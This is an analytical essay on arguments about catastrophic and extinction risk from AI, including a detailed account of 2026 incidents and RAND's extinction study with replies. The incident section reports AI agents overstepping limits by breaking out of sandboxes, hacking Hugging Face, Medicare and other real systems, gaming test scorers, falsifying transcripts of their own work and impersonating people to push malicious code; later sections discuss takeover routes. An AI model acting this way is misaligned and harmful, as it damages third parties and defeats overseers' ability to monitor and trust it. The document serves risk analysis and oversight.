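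Whether AI could reach that level quickly depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The philosopher David Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent system will be proportionately better at designing AI. If each generation were 10 per cent more capable than the last, then after 25 generations the systems would be more than ten times as capable as the first. But if each gain were half the size of the one before, so that 10 per cent was followed by 5 and then 2.5, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 per cent. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Chalmers hasn't given enough reason to expect proportional gains. Bales and colleagues find neither side fully convincing, and add that it may not make sense to call one system "10 per cent more intelligent" than another.

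An AI might not need to be superintelligent to threaten humanity, because software is easy to copy. If each copy of a system as capable as a person needed a whole server drawing 10 kilowatts, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could run nearly 95,000 copies at once, and more if each server handled several tasks. The copies could work day and night and share what they learned. Bales and colleagues say that their numbers might give such systems considerable power if they cooperated. But copies with different tasks and instructions might compete or report one another. They would also need chips and electricity, which people could refuse to provide.

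The third possibility is that people hand over power voluntarily, in which case no system has to escape. A company may let AI agents manage its money because they do it well, and an army may let AI control its drones because human pilots react too slowly. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a future in which millions of AI systems at roughly human level run large parts of the economy and control weapons.

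The warehouse argument is that software is safe because it can't affect the outside world without a connection to it. The most direct answer is that people connect software to things to make it useful. The main objection to this answer is that people can take back the tasks they hand over. They usually can for any single task, but it would be harder if the staff who used to do the work had left and competitors were still using AI.

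#### From power to catastrophe

An AI with a great deal of power could compete with people for resources or try to disempower them so that they couldn't interfere. Bales and colleagues think either could be catastrophic, but they use "catastrophe" to mean globally devastating harm or a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. So their argument could succeed without showing that humanity would go extinct.

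The power-seeking argument makes a better case for disempowerment than for extinction. People who controlled weapons, data centres and power stations could interfere with an AI, but a few thousand survivors on remote islands hardly could, so an AI that had already disempowered everyone would have little reason to hunt them down. They might still die if it changed the whole planet, for example by covering the land with solar panels and factories, as in one of Bostrom's scenarios. But that would take an enormous amount of industry, which the AI could build only after solving its supply problem.

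#### Why anyone would deploy it

Bales and colleagues give three reasons why someone might release a system that could cause a disaster, even though a catastrophe would be bad for business. Some people wouldn't believe the warnings. Competition would push companies and governments to move quickly. And a system may appear safe during development and become dangerous only in use, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

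Vold and Harris explain how competition could have this effect, following work by Bostrom. If a safety measure can only be added late in development, a team has to pause to add it when it is close to finishing. In a tight race, a team that paused would probably lose its lead to one that didn't, while a team that was far ahead could pause and still keep its lead. The danger therefore depends partly on how close the competitors are, and an agreement on common safety standards would reduce it.

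Good intentions might not be enough either, because developers don't write an AI's behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a task, receives a score, and changes in ways that raise the score. Developers can reward the wrong thing. Researchers trained one system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. Even when the reward works in training, a system can learn a habit that is no use elsewhere. One system learned to pick up shields while monsters were attacking it, and went on collecting them when no monsters were left.

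These failures were harmless and easy to see. Vold and Harris caution that it isn't obvious whether such behaviour in simple systems is evidence about more intelligent ones. But the examples show that a system can do well in training without having learned what its designers wanted. It is much less certain that developers could find the same problem in a system able to hide it.

Bales and colleagues call the main questions unsettled, and offer their arguments as reasons to think a catastrophe plausible rather than as proof. That seems right, because almost every step faces a serious objection, but no objection rules out every path to catastrophe. Critics most often overlook the step in which people hand control to AI because doing so is useful, and that step requires the fewest assumptions about superintelligence.

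### Not obvious, but not necessarily small

A week after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Because he respected several of the signatories, he planned to talk to people who might explain it to him. Even Ord, a prominent defender of the case for existential risk from AI, had called it "clearly speculative" in *The Precipice*, as the interviewer reminds him in the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*.

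There is good support for the claim that the threat isn't obvious, but this doesn't show that the threat is small, because a danger can exist before anyone understands its mechanism. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, the gases seemed safe because they didn't burn and weren't poisonous. Scientists didn't explain how they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. People have also feared dangers that turned out not to be real, such as the possibility that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere.

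A critic who argues that the risk is small because the threat is not obvious needs another premise, such as that people would by now have seen how AI could kill everyone if it could. A similar premise is reasonable for asteroids, because astronomers understand the physics and have looked for the objects, so finding no threat is evidence that the risk is small. It is much less reasonable for AI, whose abilities change from one year to the next.

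Cappelen and colleagues try to shift more of the burden of proof to the sceptics by asking them to explain how humanity survives. They see four main possibilities. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity survives if any one of the four holds.

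The result depends heavily on how reliable each possibility is. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, it is 1 in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that anyone who considers the risk tiny must be confident in at least one of the four, or fairly confident in several. A working off switch might justify that confidence, as might a good reason to think that AI will stop improving, but the fact that AI is software does not.

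The comparison with extinction needs some care, because Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, and they look ahead a few thousand years. A sceptic who sees no reason to expect extremely powerful AI can also decline to explain how humanity would survive it, just as someone who doubts that aliens will invade doesn't have to explain how we would defend the Earth. The strength of this argument depends on whether the steady growth in AI's abilities is a reason to expect extremely powerful AI. The rate of progress makes powerful AI harder to dismiss than an alien invasion.

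People who think the risk is high still have to explain how it would happen, since a story about a hostile superintelligence can skip the hardest step. Continuations points out that a danger doesn't have to be certain to deserve attention, and that this also applies to climate change and asteroids. But Pinker complains that disaster scenarios are "cheap to play out" when nobody has to attach a probability to them.

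A useful account of how AI could cause human extinction would start with something people actually connect to AI systems, or with a way for those systems to gain access. It would cover why nobody intervened in time, what killed people, and how it reached those who lived far from any data centre, grew their own food and had nothing an AI could want.

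## What AI systems have done beyond their own computers

During 2026, AI agents broke into computers they had no permission to use. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. These break-ins are relevant to whether software can affect the outside world only through what people connect to it. Most of the best-documented ones happened during cybersecurity tests, in which developers and government evaluators turn off some of a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

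### The attack on Hugging Face

AI developers share models and data on the website of the company Hugging Face. In July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and intended them to work alone and without internet access.

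OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't offer a way in. METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models but no payment, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report.

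OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of those stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way onto the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained limited private data and a login for its messaging platform.

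The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators thought they were looking for reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On either account, the agents broke in to get a better test score, but this wouldn't have worked because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check.

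Nobody had told the agents to collect passwords or take over servers, but OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, since access helps with almost any hacking task. But the agents also got in each other's way, and some read the messages and refused to take part. One held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

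The damage was small. Hugging Face said that the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, and that it found no effect on other customers' models or data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without outside help, KQED reports. It didn't know who was responsible and had already gone to the police when it announced the attack on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of computers that supported its virtual machines. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using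 a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was.

Better safeguards would probably have prevented much of this. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In later tests, running a model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. These are the company's own estimates, made in hindsight. They suggest that the public versions of these models are much safer than the versions in the tests, but developers run their newest and most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

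### Connections made by mistake and on purpose

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude was asked to find a flag on a fictional network and was told that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other.

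In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

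The public library's automatic defences removed the malicious software. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with its models' aims, because it had told the models that everything was a simulation. It also points out that only the newest model stopped by itself, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better. The attacks were fairly basic and exploited things like weak passwords, so this kind of break-in doesn't require anything close to superintelligence.

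The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to solve a challenge on a simulated network and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That fraction isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

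In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that some attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on a person being careful.

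AISI also found that mistakes in some of the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. This can't be the full explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

### A research task in Australia

An AI agent can break into a computer without being told to hack anything. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get unpublished data from one government agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings there and created a small test file.

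OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, taken credentials or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He promised to examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

This breach did little damage, but it is harder to dismiss than an attack during a hacking test, where a model told to break into computers might be expected to break into the wrong one. This agent was looking up spending figures. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, though, so the case doesn't show that an ordinary customer's research request would end the same way.

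### How long it took people to notice

People can't switch off an agent until they notice what it is doing, and in these incidents noticing took from a few days to several months.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic, in a review |
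| UK tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security team |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review |

People clearly intervened at Hugging Face and AISI. In the other two cases, Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the break-ins from old records, so the activity ended for other reasons. OpenAI waited until 10 September, 83 days after the Medicare breach, to email the responsible agency, and used an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

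Reviews like these depend on accurate records. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had researched how to alter the transcripts of their own work, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool a test scorer, but the security team needs the same records.

Companies may also fail to stop an incident promptly after detecting it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His complaint also alleges that on 20 September an agent left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in.

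Bonta counts at least 80 incidents at the company, though not all of them were necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested his claims. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Some evidence suggests that the problem extends to Google's models. In October a company called Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language account based on reporting by BleepingComputer. About 40 agents then probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI for administrators' credentials and private test records. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm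 this. If the account is right, the instructions help explain why the agents persisted, but they didn't include attacking a website.

### Whether the premise survives

A supporter of the warehouse argument could say that these events fit its premise. People built every network that the agents used, and in the UK tests people had also turned on the internet access. Only the Hugging Face attack clearly began with agents making a connection that their developer had tried to prevent.

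But if the premise allows for all of this, it is no longer very reassuring. Connecting an agent to the internet so it can download tools also connects it to every poorly protected computer online. AISI intended only to allow the downloads. The sandbox can also fail, as it did at OpenAI, or turn out never to have been closed, as at Anthropic. The agents stayed on computers in a building, but they affected companies, governments and individual programmers elsewhere.

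None of these effects came close to a global catastrophe, and human criminals have done far more damage with computers. Cyprus Mail notes that a breach at the Australian insurer Medibank in 2022 exposed the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers, whereas the most serious impact Anthropic found involved several hundred rows of a database.

The incidents caused little harm partly because of what the agents were trying to do. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for help with a test, but an intruder with complete control of a server can usually delete everything on it. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what these agents pursued than of the most damage they could have done. Still, even deleting all of Hugging Face's data would not have threatened anyone's life, though it would have been very expensive for the company and its customers.

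The published cases may also misrepresent how common such behaviour is. Leaving out undetected cases would understate it, but most published cases come from tests with unusually hard tasks and weak safeguards, which would exaggerate how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Acting through people

An AI system can also affect the world by persuading someone to do something for it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

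Many people will give money away if asked well. Persuading an engineer to disable a safety system, or a scientist to make something dangerous, is much harder, so a study of donations is weak evidence that AI could do either. The open-source maintainer who rejected the malicious code had good reasons to be suspicious, and the invented people didn't overcome that suspicion.

An AI system that rarely persuades people to help it could partly make up for this by contacting many of them. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to a harmful request. A system that contacted a million people would then find about 100 who agreed, although that many suspicious messages would probably attract attention long before the system finished sending them. A plan that needs one gullible person is more worrying than one that needs many people to cooperate secretly for years.

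The systems of 2026 could also be quite bad at getting what they needed from people. Mythos 5 needed an account to upload its malicious software, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system quickly making a fortune, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed at all of them. It then found an email provider that didn't require one.

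### Physical work

AI could contribute to mass deaths by helping someone with little training make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this idea in a randomised trial in which 153 novices carried out biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core series of tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group did, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group.

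If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people versus five. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole series, but so few people succeeded that it probably would not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The result is a good reason not to assume that a model that answers biology questions well can make a beginner competent in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about what today's models could do for a trained biologist.

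AI systems could do physical work without human help if they controlled laboratory equipment and robots directly, and people are starting to connect them. Anthropic has announced a research preview of a shared standard for AI agents that operate physical devices, and its first users are scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers. A standard could make these connections safer as well as easier. But an automated laboratory, like a power grid or a data centre, still needs people to deliver materials, repair instruments and handle problems the machines can't.

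The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on human work too. Their activity declined after many of their runs at OpenAI ended on 12 July, although METR doesn't know why so many ended then. Later that month, administrator access to OpenAI's cluster would have let agents change the programs on those computers, but not produce electricity or replace a broken chip. After OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own tests, its staff could still stop the remaining runs and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude never copied itself to another computer.

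## RAND's test of whether AI could kill everyone, and the replies

The break-ins of 2026 did little damage, so they don't show how much harm a far more capable AI could do if it set out to kill people. Three researchers at RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, had already studied the most extreme case, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). As Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

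RAND's researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They also excluded any outcome with survivors, even if society collapsed.

These choices let the researchers avoid the dispute about whether AI systems would seek power. They also gave the study a claim that evidence could refute. Critics often say that stories about AI and extinction lack such a claim, as Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, does in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. A single convincing scenario would refute RAND's hypothesis, but the study could never have proved AI harmless, because a fourth scenario might work even if the first three failed. And because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a scenario that might work but that nobody can be sure about would not refute it.

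### Nuclear war, disease and deliberate warming

The team chose three hazards that people commonly regard as threats to humanity's existence, and looked at how an AI might exploit each one.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways RAND's researchers thought AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive leaders, either with persuasive messages about an enemy or with false technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control through computer networks. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

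Vermeer expects survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. He adds that even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The comparison with the asteroid would settle the matter only if people could survive a repeat of that impact. According to RAND's separate 2024 assessment, they would die out unless they had prepared well ahead. But the other two reasons don't depend on the asteroid, and some countries could probably still grow food during a nuclear winter, so the conclusion about nuclear war still seems right.

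Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that infected everyone and killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of people, or all but one in 2 million.

However, the total number of survivors can mislead. With one survivor in 10,000, a city of a million people would have about 100 left, but most villages of 500 would have none. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe could end the species by killing nearly everyone and leaving the rest unable to support themselves or have children. Some of the 800,000 survivors would be in that position, although a city of 10 million would have about a thousand people left.

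The number of people who avoid infection matters even more. If a disease killed everyone it infected but one person in 1,000 avoided infection, 8 million people would survive. Many of them would probably be in isolated communities that already had food and tools.

The RAND team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread the pathogens around the world. The main obstacle to extinction was that communities would isolate themselves once they recognised the danger, so an AI would have to reach them and kill the people there. The team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

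Scripps News reports a disagreement about whether software could get even that far. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, can easily imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares suggests an AI could instead use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole construction. He thinks an attempt would be more likely to fail than succeed.

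Xing's objection is strongest if the system gets only one attempt. A system that could run experiments and learn from its failures, as drug developers do, would have better odds. But those experiments would take time and equipment, and each one would give people another chance to notice.

The third scenario involved the climate. The team concluded that an AI couldn't cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move to places that were still habitable, even if only at the poles. Deliberate warming with industrial gases was different, because some of them trap far more heat than CO<sub>2</sub> and remain in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people, and that this is less than the mass of plastic people make each year.

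The RAND researchers were most confident of extinction in this scenario. According to The Sociable, they called it "a true extinction threat" and said it might falsify their hypothesis. They also said it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in it.

It would also be hard to carry out in secret. Making gas on this scale would require an industry comparable to plastics, with factories, raw materials and a lot of electricity. Scientists could detect the gases in the air, and because the oceans warm slowly, people would have some time to find and close the factories. They might also try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. But closing the factories wouldn't remove the gases already released, so finding them late might not prevent extinction.

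The three hazards could also occur together. In the study's example, a pathogen whose lethality had fallen to 99 per cent or below might still cause extinction if nuclear weapons struck the places where people survived. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, according to the study. If, for example, a few thousand survivors had a 1 per cent chance of dying out each year, their chance of lasting a century would be only about 37 per cent.

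This qualification matters because the team's main conclusions treat each hazard separately. But combining hazards could also make an attack less effective. A nuclear war might stop the travel that was spreading the disease, or destroy the power supply the AI needed.

The *Los Angeles Times* opinion column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) doesn't convey this uncertainty. It suggests that the researchers thought people probably should rule out extinction, and says that all three threats require human action. But the study concludes that extinction would be implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and an AI could be that actor. The column also quotes a more recent remark by Vermeer, who said forecasts of extinction from AI are "better understood as prophecies" because they depend on critical assumptions that nobody can test. That is a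 fair criticism of many forecasts, but the claim that humans are too adaptable to wipe out is also hard to test.

### What an AI would need

The RAND team identified four things that an AI would need in order to kill everyone:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
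- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The last requirement is convincing for disease, since an AI would have to keep hunting for survivors after the power grid had lost its workers. It is less convincing for deliberate warming, because long-lived gases would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped running. The study rightly leaves it out of the minimum requirements for that scenario.

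An AI also probably wouldn't need to aim for extinction, since people could die as a side effect of its other aims, as Soares warns. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that a system could behave catastrophically without malevolent intent. RAND's claim that extinction couldn't happen by accident is reasonable for the three scenarios it studied, each of which needs a sustained effort against people trying to survive. The claim doesn't cover an industrial expansion so large that it destroyed farmland and water supplies everywhere, though an AI could hardly build that much without anyone noticing.

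The four requirements can serve as warning signs because people can look for each of them before a catastrophe. There is already some evidence of deception. In 2026, agents altered records of their own work, and one invented several people to pressure a programmer. None of the agents appeared to intend to harm anyone. There is much less evidence of AI control over physical systems, and no AI can yet keep its own power supply and computers running. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

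Some of these signs are much easier to monitor than others. People can count robots and inspect power plants, and a company couldn't secretly automate every mine and chip factory its computers depended on. An AI's objective is far harder to inspect, and a system capable of deception might hide it. So the need for human maintainers may be the most useful of the four signs to monitor, even though it matters least in the warming scenario.

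Vermeer also recommends measures that would help whatever the source of the danger, such as reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance.

### The reply that control would come first

About a month after the report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, published *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It first objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to the three scenarios of nuclear war, disease and climate change, and that people can't reliably predict what something much smarter than they are would do.

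That is a fair criticism of any claim that the list is complete. But a superintelligent system would still need energy, materials and time, and no one can check the claim that "it would think of something". One reader commented under the post that the Observatory should have offered at least one strategy that RAND missed.

The Observatory's more important objection is that an AI wouldn't have to attack everyone at once. It could take control first, as conquerors usually do. The Netherlands, with about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was roughly 0.013 per cent of the population, and the same share of today's 8 billion people would be about 1 million. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A commenter on the post goes further and says the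 AI would have billions of years.

The Observatory also suggests that an AI might take control with little violence by spreading false stories through the media until people no longer wanted to resist, or by stealing money from banks to hire people. Hiring people would make it less dependent on robots, which RAND thought an AI would need for an attack with pathogens.

Rotterdam is a convenient example, though. Over the following months, German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain, or roughly 0.09 per cent of the population. This was seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam, yet Britain fought on. The Netherlands also faced a German army that was already in the country and able to occupy it, and the occupation ended after five years.

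An AI would have to stay in control much longer to have unlimited time. If people had a 1 per cent chance each year of regaining control, the AI would have about a 37 per cent chance of still being in charge after a century, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance after a thousand years. The claim about billions of years therefore assumes that people would have almost no chance of ever regaining control.

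If an AI gained permanent control, several of the obstacles in RAND's study would disappear. It could search remote islands openly, and it wouldn't have to hide a chemical industry. It could also use human workers to build the machines that would eventually replace them. The Observatory is right that RAND didn't test this route, and that an AI might have to kill far fewer people to gain control than to cause extinction directly.

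But the reply assumes that an AI would gain control, which is the step sceptics dispute most. Another comment under the post accuses the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

Control also wouldn't give an AI a reason to kill people who could no longer interfere with it. Whether it then caused extinction would depend on its goals, which RAND chose not to study. The Observatory's reply therefore shows a gap in RAND's argument but doesn't establish its stronger claim that the critical errors "invalidate the conclusion".

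### Outcomes with survivors

The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports on a panel of four RAND researchers who disagreed about the threat from AI. Welburn and Kalra didn't consider AI an irreversible threat at present, and Kalra stressed how resilient humans have been. Boudreaux and Alstott thought AI did threaten humanity's future, and noted that it could have catastrophic effects other than extinction.

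Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In an irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's long-term course.

Each outcome needs its own argument:

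| Outcome | Could people still be alive? | What an argument has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | Why no group survives anywhere |
| Irreversible collapse | Yes | Why the survivors never rebuild |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, perhaps in comfort | Why people never regain control |

The outcomes can overlap or follow one another. For example, the survivors of a collapse might lose the ability to have children and die out decades later. Sienicki and Sienicki would not call this extinction until the last person died, and they would want a biological explanation of why the survivors were going to die out.

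They also divide the route to catastrophe into steps. First, an AI system, or someone using it, starts something dangerous. This has serious effects in the real world, and those effects spread widely. People fail to stop them, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe. Finally, people fail to preserve or recover what they need, leading to extinction or another permanent loss. Some of these steps may happen at the same time. Blocking one essential step stops that route, though there may be other routes.

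The attack on Hugging Face completed only the early steps. Agents started something nobody had asked for, and it had real effects on another company, but the damage didn't spread widely and people stopped the attack. It is therefore good evidence that the first steps can happen, but much weaker evidence about the later ones. RAND looked mostly at the last step, asking why every attempt to preserve human life would fail.

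Disempowerment can also happen without a disaster. People hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose real influence over them, and then lose the means of changing the arrangement. Handing over decisions doesn't permanently end human control if people can still replace the system, overrule it or elect a government that will.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the general concern as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them: *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*). The gap widens if AI's abilities grow faster than people's control over it. Nobody has a common scale for measuring the two quantities, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the equation is only shorthand without one. They also note that a widening gap needn't be dangerous if the safeguards still have a large enough margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. They give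 no probability for any of the three outcomes.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes risks by how a catastrophe develops. In the decisive type, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that people can't control. In the accumulative type, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

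Kasirzadeh's examples of the smaller harms include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, discrimination, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. These harms can make one another worse. For instance, false information may weaken trust in elections, and a government that few people trust may struggle to respond to a cyberattack or a financial crisis. A shock that a healthy society could absorb might then bring down several systems that depend on each other.

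AI could also be a risk factor, making a catastrophe from another cause more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that an AI arms race between two nuclear powers could make a first strike more likely if the race escalated into military conflict. Better tools for stealing or protecting secrets might also contribute.

The accumulative account has the advantage of not requiring superintelligence and of starting with harms that people can already study. Its weakest part is the claim that these harms could end in irreversible collapse. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and the fall of governments, so anyone who predicts such a collapse has to explain why this one would be different. Kasirzadeh thinks the danger becomes existential once the harms pass a critical threshold, but leaves evaluating such thresholds to other research. Without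 a known threshold, it is hard to tell whether a society is close to collapse or merely has a lot of problems.

Kulveit and colleagues describe another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, refuse orders or move away, which gives them some power even where their legal rights are weak. If AI did most of this work more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. Companies that relied on AI could then use their wealth to influence laws and culture, making it harder for people to reverse the change.

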